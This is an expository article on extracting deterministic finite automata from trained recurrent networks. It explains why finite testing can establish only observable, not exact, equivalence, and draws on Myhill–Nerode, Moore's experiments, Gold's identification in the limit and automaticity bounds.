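# Observable equivalence and the limits of extracting exact finite automata from recurrent networks

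## What are a recurrent network and a finite automaton, and what does extraction do?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it updates a vector of numbers, called the hidden vector, which holds whatever the network retains of the sequence so far. A finite automaton also processes a sequence one symbol at a time, but instead of a hidden vector it has a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol.

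Automaton extraction is the attempt to build, from a trained recurrent network, a finite automaton that behaves like it. An engineer can draw a small automaton and check its properties with standard algorithms, but can't simply read from a network's weights which sequences the network will accept.

### Strings, languages and automata

An alphabet, written Σ, is a finite set of symbols, such as {0, 1}. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, such as 0110. The empty string, written ε, has no symbols. There are infinitely many strings, because adding a symbol to any string makes a longer one. A language is any set of strings. For example, the set of all strings with an even number of 1s is a language. It contains ε, 0, 11 and 0110, but not 1 or 10110.

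A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has five parts:

- a finite set Q of states;
- an alphabet Σ;
- a transition function δ, which gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol;
- an initial state q0 in Q;
- a set F of accepting states, drawn from Q.

The DFA starts in q0 and reads a string one symbol at a time, using δ to find each next state. It accepts the string if the last state is in F and rejects the string otherwise. The language of the DFA is the set of strings it accepts, and a language is regular if it is the language of some DFA.

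Two states are enough for the language of strings with an even number of 1s:

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (even so far; initial state) | E | O | yes |
| O (odd so far) | O | E | no |

On the string 1011, the automaton starts in E and passes through O, O, E and O. It ends in O and correctly rejects the string, which has three 1s. The same two states are enough for a string of a million symbols. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks on this problem, which they call the streaming parity task. Their networks output 1 when the number of 1s is odd, so an output of 1 corresponds to rejection by this automaton.

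### The network as an automaton

A recurrent network that gives a yes-or-no answer for each string is an RNN-acceptor, a term from Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. It has an initial vector h(0), an update function g and a classifier f. For a string with symbols x(1), x(2), …, x(n) the network computes

h(t+1) = g(h(t), x(t+1))

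until the string ends, and the answer is f(h(n)), accept or reject. Training sets the weights inside g and f. In the simplest design, the Elman network, g multiplies the old vector and the new symbol by weight matrices, adds the results and a constant, and squashes each entry into the range between −1 and 1. Later designs such as the LSTM and the GRU have more elaborate update functions, but the scheme is the same.

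A toy network with a single hidden number shows how close this is to a DFA. Let h(0) = 0, let g(h, x) = h + x − 2hx, and let f accept when h is below 1/2. A 0 leaves h as it was. A 1 turns 0 into 1, and turns 1 into 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. On 1011 the hidden number goes 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, and the network rejects. It only ever takes two values, so this network is the even-number-of-1s automaton in different notation. (The product hx, hidden value times input, is the mark of what the literature calls a second-order network.)

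*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) defines a "sequential machine" that covers both finite automata and recurrent networks. It has an arbitrary set of states, an initial state, a transition function and an output function. The machine is a DFA if its state set is finite and its outputs are 0 and 1, and it can be a recurrent network if its states are vectors of real numbers. An RNN-acceptor is therefore also a deterministic automaton, but it may have infinitely many states.

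A network that reaches infinitely many states can still recognize a simple language. A second toy network has h(0) = 0, g(h, x) = (h + x)/2, and accepts when h is at least 1/2. In exact arithmetic, the strings 1, 10, 100, 1000 lead to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and adding more zeros never repeats a value. But the network accepts exactly the strings that end in 1, because the last symbol contributes 1/2 if it is a 1 and nothing if it is a 0, while all earlier symbols together contribute less than 1/2. A two-state DFA accepts the same language, so counting a network's hidden vectors does not show how many states its language needs.

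### When two prefixes are interchangeable

The right way to compare two strings u and v is by which extensions put them in the language L. A distinguishing extension is a string z such that exactly one of uz and vz belongs to L. If no such z exists, u and v are interchangeable, because adding the same string to both gives two strings that are either both in L or both outside it. This relation sorts all strings into classes of interchangeable strings.

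John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the Myhill–Nerode theorem in 1957: L is regular if and only if the number of classes is finite. When it is finite, it equals the number of states in the smallest DFA for L, which is unique apart from the names of its states.

To prove this, suppose that u and v lead some DFA for L into the same state. Then for any continuation z, the DFA either accepts both uz and vz or rejects both, so no z can separate u from v. Strings from different classes must therefore lead to different states, and no DFA for L can have fewer states than there are classes. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, they can serve as the states of a DFA for L. The initial state is the class of ε, a symbol a leads from the class of u to the class of ua, and a class is accepting if its members belong to L. The transitions are well defined, because if some z separated ua from va,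 then az would separate u from v.

In the running example, if u and v both have an even number of 1s, then uz and vz have the same parity for every z, so u and v are interchangeable. The same holds for two strings with an odd number of 1s. An even string and an odd string are not interchangeable, because the empty extension separates them. There are therefore exactly two classes. A 0 keeps a string in its class and a 1 moves it to the other, which reproduces the table above. No smaller DFA recognizes this language, because a DFA with a single state accepts either every string or none.

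A DFA can have more states than it needs. For example, a DFA that counts 1s modulo 4, with states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and accepts in 0 and 2 has the same language as the two-state machine. John Hopcroft's 1971 minimisation algorithm removes the surplus states. It starts with two groups, the accepting states {0, 2} and the rejecting states {1, 3}, and splits a group whenever some symbol sends two of its members into different groups. No symbol does so here, so each group becomes one state, and the result is again the machine with states E and O.

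### What goes in, what comes out, and what it is for

Every extraction method produces a DFA from a trained network that it can run on strings. Some methods use only the network's accept or reject outputs, while others also record its hidden vectors.

van Rossem and Saxe's procedure is about the simplest there is. It makes a state of the hidden vector after each string in a given set, counts vectors within a small distance of each other as one state, finds the transitions by applying g, and labels the states by applying f. They applied it throughout the training of a network with 100 hidden units on all strings of up to 10 symbols. The extracted automaton first grew into a tree with separate branches for separate strings. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton closed up on itself, and the error on long strings fell at the same time (they tested lengths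 up to 10,000). The final automaton still had far more than two states. Hopcroft's algorithm reduced it to the two-state parity automaton.

Extraction involves three languages, which can differ: the one the trainer intended, the one the network accepts, and the one the extracted DFA accepts. In an early experiment, reported in 1991 in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues had a program generate a random 10-state DFA, which they did not look at. They trained small second-order networks on 1,000 strings labelled by this DFA, then extracted automata from the networks. Their best guess at the hidden DFA was exactly right, but the networks themselves made errors on the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually on less than 1% of them.

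Giles and colleagues counted this as a success, which it is if the goal is to recover the hidden grammar. But the DFA does not predict what the network will do on the strings the network gets wrong, because the DFA classifies those strings correctly.

People extract automata for several purposes. One is to understand what the network has learned. Marzouk's long-term goal is a kind of compiler that turns the weights into a symbolic program, which engineers could debug and check with ordinary software verification tools. Another is to test the network. Weiss and colleagues applied their method to networks with 100% accuracy on both training and test data, and found that some of them had not learned the intended language. The method also found specific strings that these networks misclassified.

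Verification is the most demanding use of extraction. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that must act while seeing only part of their situation. It replaces the agent's recurrent network with a finite-state controller that matches the network's decisions on sampled runs as closely as possible, so that model-based verification can be applied to the controller. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) argue that in safety-critical settings, explaining individual predictions does little to characterise the whole model, and that one should extract a symbolic substitute and reason about it instead.

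A proof about the extracted automaton applies to the network only as far as the two agree. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) limits its certificates to the extracted discrete model and needs further assumptions to transfer correctness to the running network.

### Two kinds of query

Much of the recent work treats the network as a source of answers to two types of query. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query asks whether a hypothesis DFA accepts exactly the network's language, and the answer is either yes or a counterexample, a string on which the two disagree. For the parity network and the one-state DFA that accepts everything, the string 1 is a counterexample. Dana Angluin's 1987 L* algorithm learns any regular language exactly from correct answers to these two types of query.

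A single run of the network answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are harder, and a comparison with ordinary automata helps explain why. Two DFAs can be compared by running them side by side and noting the pairs of states they reach together. For the two-state parity automaton and the four-state version above, the pairs are (E, 0), (O, 1), (E, 2) and (O, 3), after which the next 1 leads back to (E, 0). In every pair, both automata accept or both reject, so checking these four pairs is enough to show that they agree on every string of every length.

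If one of the machines is a recurrent network, each pair consists of a hidden vector and a DFA state. The vectors may never repeat, as in the second toy network, and then the list of pairs can never be completed. Weiss and colleagues judge the equivalence query "likely to be intractable" for a recurrent network and use an approximation. Their stated aim is a DFA "observably equivalent" to the network, and they call exact equality of languages a much more difficult task.

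### From 1991 to 2026

Around 1991, Giles and colleagues began with second-order networks of a few hidden units, grouping the hidden vectors into states, and most extraction methods did the same for more than two decades. In 2018, Weiss and colleagues instead used a trained network as the teacher in L*, working with the LSTM and GRU designs then in common use. Both lines of work continue. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, learn automata from recorded runs, without queries, and extend the idea to inputs that are real numbers instead of symbols from a finite alphabet. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, group hidden vectors to build automata that rewrite strings, for instance from a verb to its inflected form, and test them on real language data. They want accurate and efficient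 transducers more than an explanation of the network. da Silva and Yovine apply the query-based approach to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and to languages with nested brackets, which no DFA can handle in full. Their equivalence query draws random test cases and returns "equivalent" if it finds no disagreement among them.

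## Why can a finite sample show only observable equivalence?

Weiss and colleagues aim for a DFA that classifies strings "in a manner observably equivalent" to the network, and they remark that exact equality would be much harder to reach. Both the goal and the remark are worded the same way in the 2018 conference paper and the extended version of 2022.

In a footnote to the remark in the extended version, the authors write that some recurrent architectures can count, so a DFA may be unable to represent the network's language at all. This is a reason why an exact DFA may not exist. They give no figure for the number or length of samples an exact extraction would need. Even when an exact DFA does exist and is tiny, running the network on any finite number of strings can't confirm that the DFA is exact.

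Weiss and colleagues don't formally define "observably equivalent". In programming-language theory, two programs are "observationally equivalent" if no surrounding program could ever tell them apart. For machines that accept or reject strings, this would mean accepting exactly the same strings, a goal Weiss and colleagues set aside. They must mean something weaker, that the two machines agree on every string someone has checked. The strength of that evidence depends on which strings were checked.

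### Four kinds of agreement

Let D be the set of strings on which the network and the DFA disagree. Here are four claims that one might make about D, from the strongest down:

- exact equivalence: D is empty;
- agreement up to length m: D contains no string of m or fewer symbols;
- agreement on S: D contains no string from S, where S is some stated set, such as a test set;
- error of at most ε under a distribution P: a string drawn at random from P lands in D with probability at most ε.

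Exact equivalence implies everything else on the list. Agreement up to length m implies agreement on any set S whose strings all have at most m symbols. It also limits the error under P to the probability that P gives to strings longer than m. The implications do not run the other way for any single finite S, any single m, or any single ε above zero. (Agreement up to every m at once would be exact equivalence, since every string has some length. But a test has to stop at a particular m.)

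An error bound covers all strings collectively, but it guarantees the DFA's answer on very few individual strings. Suppose the error is at most one in a million. Any string that P produces with a probability above one in a million must then lie outside D, because if it were in D, it alone would push the error over the limit. There are fewer than a million such strings, and possibly none. The DFA's answer could be wrong on any other string.

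The choice of distribution matters just as much. In one experiment, Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU network on strings with balanced parentheses, over an alphabet of two parentheses and 26 letters. They then extracted a DFA from it, looking for counterexamples among up to 1,000 random strings of each length, with every symbol equally likely. After 400 seconds, the extracted DFA could handle parentheses nested at most two deep. Uniform random strings almost never contain deep, correctly balanced nesting, so the sampler missed the strings on which the DFA was wrong. The training set contained many such strings, and on that set the DFA agreed with the network only 87% of the time.

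Weiss and colleagues evaluated their own method more broadly, using small regular languages. They compared each extracted DFA with its network on the network's training set and on 1,000 random words at each of four lengths (10, 50, 100 and 1,000). Wherever the networks had perfect test accuracy, the DFAs agreed with them on all of these words. This shows agreement on a stated and fairly demanding set S. But with a three-letter alphabet there are 59,049 words of length 10, so the sample covers at most 1.7% of them, and it covers a far smaller share of the roughly 7 × 10^23 words of length 50.

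### The argument

Let S be any finite set of strings, let m be the length of its longest member, and suppose that a DFA A agrees with the network on all of S. Now take any language K whatever. Build a new language from A and K as follows:

- a string of at most m symbols belongs to the new language if A accepts it;
- a string of more than m symbols belongs to the new language if it is in K.

Every string in S has at most m symbols, so the new language agrees with A, and therefore with the network, on S. The sample gives no reason to prefer A to the new language. Since K was arbitrary, there is such a language for every possible way of sorting the strings longer than m into accepted and rejected.

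A rival language can include or exclude each of the infinitely many strings longer than m, so there are uncountably many rivals, by Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. There are only countably many DFAs, because each has a finite table and all finite tables can be listed one after another. So all but countably many of the rivals are not regular.

That count may overstate the problem, because no computer program could decide most of these languages. But infinitely many regular languages also agree with A on every string in S. Reversing A's answer on any single string outside S produces one, because changing a regular language on finitely many strings leaves it regular. There are infinitely many strings outside S, and each gives a different language.

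Automata that agree with A on every string in S can also differ from it on a short string if S leaves out some strings of m or fewer symbols, as nearly every real test set does. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM network to recognize simple email addresses, and it reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. A DFA for the intended format would therefore have agreed with the network on all 42,000. Yet the network accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. The alphabet has 38 symbols, so there are about three billion strings of that length.

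The tester can draw strings at random, go through them in order, or choose each one based on the network's previous outputs. The argument applies in every case, because at any point the tester has run the network on only finitely many strings.

According to a Technion web page about the extraction method, a true equivalence check would require checking infinitely many strings, so more samples bring more confidence but never certainty. This is right for a tester who sees only whether the network accepts or rejects each string, but part of the reason is that such a tester has no finite list of states to check. Two DFAs can be proved equivalent despite the infinite number of strings because their states can be listed. For the two parity automata, checking four pairs of states was enough to prove that they agree on every string.

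A may still be exactly equivalent to the network, since the sample would look the same if it were. A finite sample can prove that the two differ, because one string on which they disagree is enough. It can also show that the network's language needs at least a certain number of states. If the network accepts uz and rejects vz, then u and v are not interchangeable, and any DFA for the language needs separate states for them. A sample that distinguishes every pair among k prefixes in this way proves that the DFA needs at least k states. To prove by testing that u and v are interchangeable, one would have to try every extension z.

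### A machine that switches at length 50

A hypothetical "switch machine" accepts a string of up to 50 symbols if it contains an even number of 1s, and a longer string if it contains an odd number.

The switch machine agrees with the two-state parity automaton on every string of at most 50 symbols. There are 2^51 − 1 of these, about 2.25 × 10^15, which is more than anyone will test. A computer checking a million a second would need 71 years to check them all. The two machines disagree on every longer string, and therefore on all but a finite number of strings. If a longer string has an even number of 1s, the parity automaton accepts it and the switch machine rejects it. If the number is odd, the parity automaton rejects it and the switch machine accepts it.

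The parity automaton's error can be negligible or large, depending on the distribution P. If P gives length 0 a probability of 1/2, length 1 a probability of 1/4, and so on, the probability of a string longer than 50 symbols is 2^−51, so the error is about 4 in 10^16. If instead every length from 1 to 100 is equally likely, as in the training sets that Weiss and colleagues used for their small regular languages, the error is one half.

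The switch machine is itself a finite automaton. Its states must record the length so far (0, 1, …, 50 or "more than 50") and whether the number of 1s is even or odd, which gives 52 × 2 = 104 states. One of these is never reached, because a string of length 0 can't contain an odd number of 1s, so the minimal DFA has 103 states.

A small recurrent network can realize it. Use hidden units that are always 0 or 1, and write [condition] for 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. There are 53 units, named a, b and c1 to c51, and all start at 0. On reading a symbol x, the network updates them all at once from their old values:

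a ← [a + b − x ≥ 1]

b ← [x − a − b ≥ 1]

c1 ← 1, and ci ← [c(i−1) ≥ 1] for i = 2, …, 51

At every step, a + b is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. On the string 11, for example, b turns on at the first 1, and both a and b are off at the second. The c units form a chain along which a signal moves one place per symbol, so c51 turns on at the 51st symbol and stays on. The classifier accepts when a + b equals c51. It therefore accepts strings of up to 50 symbols if they have an even number of 1s, and longer strings if they have an odd number.

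This network is not large, since the smallest ones in Weiss and colleagues' experiments had a hidden size of 50. A binary counter would also need fewer units than the chain. It uses only two such units per binary digit, plus one that turns on when the counter overflows and then stays on. With 23 digits and the two parity units, the network has 49 hidden units and switches after 8,388,607 symbols. van Rossem and Saxe tested their parity networks on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, a severe test by ordinary standards. A network with 49 units could answer correctly on all of those strings and still give the wrong answer on every sufficiently long one.

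These networks are built by hand, and nobody has reported that training produces one. They show that the rivals in the finite-sample argument include machines of ordinary size.

### Moore's sealed boxes

Edward F. Moore proved a version of this result in 1956, in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. Moore's machines are finite and deterministic, and an experimenter can feed in symbols and read the outputs but can't look inside. In a simple experiment, the experimenter has one copy of the machine and feeds it one sequence. In a multiple experiment, the experimenter has several copies, or can reset the machine, and so can try many sequences from the same starting state. Testing a recurrent network is a multiple experiment, because the network restarts from h(0) for each string.

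Moore showed that for any machine and any multiple experiment on it, there is another machine that would give the same results in that experiment but different results in some further experiment. The switch machine shows how to build one. The new machine copies the original while counting symbols, then behaves differently once the count exceeds the length of the longest sequence in the experiment.

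Moore's theorem is a stronger argument here than the fact that there are uncountably many languages, because all of Moore's machines are finite. Even someone who is certain that the box holds a finite automaton can't identify it from a finite experiment without knowing an upper limit on its number of states. If they know such a limit, finitely many strings are enough. Otherwise, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can identify every automaton from its behaviour.

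The same article adds that one can nevertheless identify a great part of these automata, and one of its results helps explain why. Suppose the experimenter has the full table of an automaton with r states, m input symbols and p output symbols, and has to find out which of two states it started in. For almost all automata, an experiment of at most log_m log_p r + 4 symbols will do. With 104 states and two symbols each for input and output, the formula gives fewer than seven symbols. (It is a statement about large r, so this is only a rough guide.)

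The switch machine is very unusual in this respect. Its initial state and the state it occupies after more than 50 symbols containing an odd number of 1s behave identically for the next 50 symbols. From either state, the machine accepts after an even number of further 1s and rejects after an odd number. The two states first differ at the 51st symbol. Filling in transition tables at random would hardly ever produce a machine like this, but training a network is a different process, and how often trained networks behave this way is an empirical question.

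### Gold's learner

A hypothesis may improve as testing continues. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asked what a learner can achieve if the data never run out. At each step, the learner receives one more piece of information about an unknown language and guesses which language it is. According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a class of languages is learnable if the learner has a method that works for every language in the class, meaning that after some finite time all the guesses are the same and correct.

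Gold considered two sources of information. A text lists the strings in the language, in any order, each at least once. An informant lists all strings and labels each as in the language or not. Gold found that the regular languages are learnable from an informant but not from a text.

A network that anyone can run on any string serves as an informant about its own language, even if it was trained only on positive examples. Weiss and colleagues also extract DFAs from language models, which learn to predict the next symbol from positive examples alone. They set a probability threshold and accept a string if the network gives every symbol in it, and the end of the string, at least that probability. They reject all other strings, so every string gets a label.

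The method for regular languages is simple enough to run by hand. The learner lists all DFAs in order of size and always guesses the first one that fits every answer so far. Suppose the informant is a parity network that labels strings in order of length. It accepts ε and 0, so the learner guesses the one-state DFA that accepts everything. The network rejects 1, which rules out that guess. The learner moves on to two-state DFAs, and the answers for 00, 01, 10 and 11 rule out all but the parity automaton. After seven strings the learner has the right DFA and will never change its guess again.

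If the informant is the switch machine instead, the first seven answers are the same, so the learner again guesses the parity automaton. It keeps that guess through all 2^51 − 1 strings of up to 50 symbols, which is more than two quadrillion strings. The parity automaton accepts the next string, 51 zeros, but the switch machine rejects it, so the learner abandons its guess. It eventually reaches the 103-state DFA and keeps it.

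In both runs the learner succeeds in Gold's sense. But after eight strings, or a billion, a learner with the right answer has seen the same data as a learner with the wrong one.

According to the encyclopedia article *Language identification in the limit*, Gold introduced for contrast a stronger standard called finite identification, in which the learner must announce after finitely many steps that its guess is correct. An even stronger standard, fixed-time identification, sets the number of steps beforehand.

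No learner can meet the standard of finite identification for the regular languages. Suppose a learner announces after n answers that the language is L. Let L′ be a language that differs from L only on one string the learner has not yet seen. L′ is also regular. If the language had been L′, the first n answers could have been the same, and the learner would then have wrongly announced L.

Someone who extracts a DFA by testing may well have an exact hypothesis already, and may have had it for a long time, but no point in the process shows that it is final. Weiss and colleagues stop their procedure when the hypothesis matches a simplified finite model of the network, and they note that this does not guarantee that the hypothesis matches the network itself.

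### Does simplicity decide between them?

A reader may reasonably object that the parity automaton is the obvious choice over the switch machine, because it has two states and the switch machine has 103. Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit the data, and they are usually right to do so.

As a reason for preferring the parity automaton, this seems right to me or to anyone running the tests.

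There are only 64 ways to fill in a two-state table over two symbols, so it is very unlikely that one of them would fit thousands of random strings while being wrong about a large share of the rest. This supports a claim of small error under the distribution that produced the strings. It doesn't establish exact equivalence, and it provides no evidence about strings that the distribution never or rarely produces.

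Suppose someone assigns prior probabilities to the parity automaton and the switch machine, then tests the network on strings of up to 50 symbols. Both machines predict every answer correctly, so the test does not change the ratio of their probabilities. If each extra state halves the prior probability, the odds favor the parity automaton by 2^101 to 1 both before and after the test, and that preference comes entirely from the prior.

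The ranking also depends on whether one counts states or hidden units. The minimal DFA for the machine that switches after 8,388,607 symbols has nearly 17 million states, compared with two for parity, but the comparison in hidden units is only 49 to two. Training adjusts a network's weights, not a table of states, so there's no obvious reason for it to favour few states as strongly as a person reading the table would.

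Results from trained networks are mixed. In van Rossem and Saxe's parity experiments, states merged during training until they formed a finite automaton, which is evidence that training favours small automata. Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU network on each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, and extracted the intended grammar from every network.

But Weiss and colleagues also trained ten LSTM networks of hidden size 50 on random five-state DFAs. The networks' test accuracy rounded to 100%, yet the extracted DFAs had 10.8 states on average. As Weiss and colleagues point out, concrete inputs to the network justify every state in a DFA their method extracts. So at least some of these networks had provably not learned any five-state language, even though the five-state DFA was simpler and fitted the test data almost perfectly.

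Another of their experiments nearly tests the simplicity rule directly. L* always proposes the smallest DFA that fits all the answers so far. To avoid accepting it too early, they normally start with a finer division of the network's hidden vectors and test 100 short random strings as a last check. Without these safeguards, the procedure usually accepted the first proposal. For GRU networks of hidden size 100, trained on ten-state DFAs, the accepted automata had 1.7 states on average and agreed with the networks on about 55% of strings. With the safeguards, the automata extracted from the same networks had 23.3 states on average and agreed with them on every string in the evaluation. The smallest automaton that fits is a good guess only once the sample is rich enough, and we can't tell from the sample alone when that is.

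Large samples don't remove the problem. Weiss and colleagues cite Gorman and Sproat (2016), who trained an LSTM-based network to imitate a finite-state machine that normalises numbers. The network made no errors on 22 million training samples or on 2.2 million further samples, but it made a few on a fresh set of 240,000, at a rate below 0.0001.

### Other architectures

The finite-sample argument requires only a machine that accepts or rejects each string and a tester who has tried finitely many strings. It therefore applies equally to recurrent networks, to state-space models, which process a sequence through a largely linear recurrence, and to transformers, which have no hidden vector that they update symbol by symbol.

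Extraction methods that rely only on answers are just as general. Weiss and colleagues describe one, published by Mayr and Yovine in 2018, as working with any neural architecture and treating the model as a complete black box. It looks for counterexamples by drawing random strings, so it can directly show agreement only on the strings it has drawn.

Transformers with a fixed context window are a special case because they can only take inputs up to a certain length. If the tester ignores longer strings, a finite test could in principle establish complete agreement by checking every string up to that length. For a window of 1,000 symbols and an alphabet of two, that would mean checking about 2 × 10^301 strings.

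## When does no automaton match the network exactly?

The switch machine has an exact DFA with 103 states, although a tester who finds it may be unable to confirm that it is the right one. Some other networks have no exact DFA because their languages are not regular, so every DFA, however large, disagrees with the network on at least one string. The two cases look alike to a tester because in both of them a hypothesis can pass every test so far and then fail on a longer string.

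### A network that counts

The simplest example is a network that reads strings over the alphabet {a, b} and has one hidden number, which starts at 0. The network adds 1 for each a, subtracts 1 for each b, and accepts if the number is 0 at the end of the string. On abba the number goes 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, so the network accepts. Its language is the set of strings with as many a's as b's.

This language has infinitely many equivalence classes, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem it is not regular and no DFA accepts it. For two prefixes a^i and a^j, made of i a's and j a's with i and j different, the extension b^i brings the first total back to 0 and the second to j − i. The network therefore accepts a^i b^i and rejects a^j b^i, so the strings ε, a, aa, aaa and so on all belong to different classes.

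In the counting network, every difference between hidden values affects some answer. The earlier toy network that accepts the strings ending in 1 also reaches infinitely many hidden values, but most of the differences between them never affect an answer.

Balanced parentheses of a single kind need the same counter, plus a rule that the total must never fall below 0, so no DFA can handle them at every depth of nesting. A single counter is enough to rule out an exact DFA, but with exact arithmetic some recurrent networks can even simulate any Turing machine, as Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) recount in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*.

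### The smallest automaton up to length m

A DFA can still agree with the counting network on all strings up to any chosen length. For strings of up to 10 symbols, 11 states are enough. The states are numbered 0 to 10, and state 0 is both the start state and the only accepting state. Each a moves the DFA up one state, wrapping from 10 to 0, and each b moves it down one state, wrapping from 0 to 10. The state is therefore the remainder when the total is divided by 11. A string of at most 10 symbols has a total between −10 and 10, and the only multiple of 11 in that range is 0, so the DFA agrees with the network on all 2,047 such strings.

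Any DFA that agrees with the network on all strings up to length 10 needs at least 11 states. The 11 prefixes ε, a, …, a^5 and b, …, b^5 have totals from −5 to 5. For any two of them, a string of at most five symbols brings the first total to 0 but not the second. Appending it to both prefixes gives two strings of at most 10 symbols, and the network accepts the first and rejects the second. The DFA must therefore reach a different state after each of the 11 prefixes.

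For any even m, the same argument with m/2 in place of 5 shows that the smallest DFA that agrees up to length m has exactly m + 1 states. In *Automaticity and Rationality*, Shallit (2000) gives this language as his first example and states the same formula for odd lengths. The smallest DFA has 3 states for length 2, 101 for length 100 and 1,001 for length 1,000, and the number of states grows without limit as the length increases.

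The 11-state DFA first fails at length 11. Eleven a's bring it back to state 0, so it accepts, while the network has a total of 11 and rejects. Eleven b's cause the same error, and these are the only two errors among the 2,048 strings of that length.

Random testing is a poor way to check whether a DFA reproduces the counting. On random strings of 10,000 symbols, with a and b equally likely, the 11-state DFA is wrong about 8% of the time. A one-state DFA that rejects everything does no counting, yet it is wrong only 0.8% of the time, because long random strings seldom have exactly as many a's as b's. Its error rate falls further as the strings get longer.

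The smallest DFA up to a given length need not be unique, either. A counter that stops at 5 and −5 instead of wrapping round also has 11 states and agrees with the network on every string of up to 10 symbols. A string of that length whose total reaches 6 has at most four symbols left, too few to bring either count back to 0. This capped counter correctly rejects eleven a's, but it accepts six a's followed by five b's, which the network rejects. Pomerance, Robson and Shallit (1995) note more generally in *Automaticity II* that many automata may share the minimum size, and that the definition does not restrict their behaviour on longer strings.

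### Automaticity and Karp's bound

In *Automaticity*, Shallit and Breitbart (1994) named the quantity in this calculation. The automaticity of a language L at length n, written A_L(n), is the number of states in the smallest DFA that agrees with L on all strings of at most n symbols. It never decreases as n grows. It is n + 1 for the counting language, and 2 for the parity language when n ≥ 1.

The switch machine's automaticity is 2 up to length 50 and jumps to 101 at length 51, because the automaton then needs a separate state for each combination of parity and length so far, up to 50. After that, automaticity rises to 103 and stays there.

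Glaister and Shallit state in *Automaticity III* that a language L is regular exactly when its automaticity A_L(n) stays below some fixed number. If L is regular, its minimal DFA agrees with it at every length, so A_L(n) never exceeds the size of that DFA. For the converse, suppose k states are enough at every length. There are only finitely many DFAs with at most k states, so at least one of them agrees with L up to infinitely many lengths, and therefore on every string.

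In *Some Bounds on the Storage Requirements of Sequential Machines and Turing Machines* (1967), Richard Karp established how slowly the automaticity of a non-regular language can grow. For any such language, there are infinitely many lengths n at which every DFA that agrees with it on strings up to length n has more than n/2 + 1 states. Shallit writes the bound as A_L(n) ≥ (n + 3)/2, which is equivalent because the number of states is a whole number.

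A short proof uses the lengths at which the automaticity rises. Suppose that the smallest DFA has p states for length n − 1 and q states for length n, with q larger than p. The two DFAs agree on all strings of up to n − 1 symbols. They can't be equivalent, because then the smaller one would also work for length n. Two inequivalent DFAs with p and q states must differ on some string of at most p + q − 2 symbols, so n is at most p + q − 2. Since p is at most q − 1, q is at least (n + 3)/2. The automaticity of a non-regular language rises without limit, so this bound holds for infinitely many lengths n.

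Karp's bound holds at infinitely many lengths, but not necessarily at every length. For example, suppose a language contains only strings of a's, with lengths 10, 100, 10,000 and so on, each the square of the one before. A DFA with 102 states is enough from length 100 to length 9,999, but the number of states must rise sharply at length 10,000. According to Shallit, the bound also can't be improved by replacing the 3 with a larger constant or the 2 with a smaller one.

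Automaticity can also grow much faster than in the counting language. Glaister and Shallit prove that it grows at least as fast as the square of the length for the strings a^n b^n c^n (n a's, then n b's, then n c's). For strings of a's and b's made of the same half written twice, such as abbabb, every possible first half needs its own state, so length 40 requires more than a million states.

### Why a growing series is not a proof

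Steady growth in the extracted DFA over the string lengths tested doesn't prove that the network's language isn't regular. A counter modulo 1,001 is itself a DFA, and it agrees with the counting network on strings up to length 1,000. Its automaticity is therefore also n + 1 up to that length and stays at 1,001 afterwards, so a tester who stopped at length 1,000 would have recorded the same series for both.

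In practice the tester would stop far earlier. Shallit notes that a simple algorithm computes the automaticity at length n, but it needs the answers on all strings of up to n symbols. With two symbols and n = 30, there are more than two billion such strings. A smaller sample gives only a lower bound on the number of states.

The proof for the counting network avoids this difficulty by using the update rule, which determines the total after a^i for every i. But it assumes that the hidden number can grow without limit. A network that stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits has finitely many states, and *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks of this kind recognise exactly the regular languages.

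### Trained networks that seem to have no exact DFA

Training can also produce networks whose languages appear not to be regular. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, trained second-order networks with two hidden units and 17 adjustable numbers on the seven small sets of example strings that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. Tomita had found the smallest DFA for each set by exhaustive search.

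Blair and Pollack analyse a trained network by splitting the hidden vectors it can reach into groups, the way Hopcroft's minimisation algorithm splits the states of a DFA. They prove that if the splitting reaches a point where each symbol leads from each group into only one group, the groups are the states of a DFA that matches the network exactly. If the language is not regular, the splitting never ends.

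A computer can't carry out this splitting exactly on a continuous square of hidden vectors. Blair and Pollack therefore replaced the square with a grid of 200 × 200 points, on which the splitting has to stop, and rounded every update to the nearest point. They then did the same with 500 × 500 points. They take automata of the same size from both grids as a sign that the network's language is regular, and a far larger automaton from the finer grid as a sign that it is not.

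| Network | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | States in Tomita's DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, after 200 epochs | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after 400 epochs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, after 200 epochs | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after 600 epochs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
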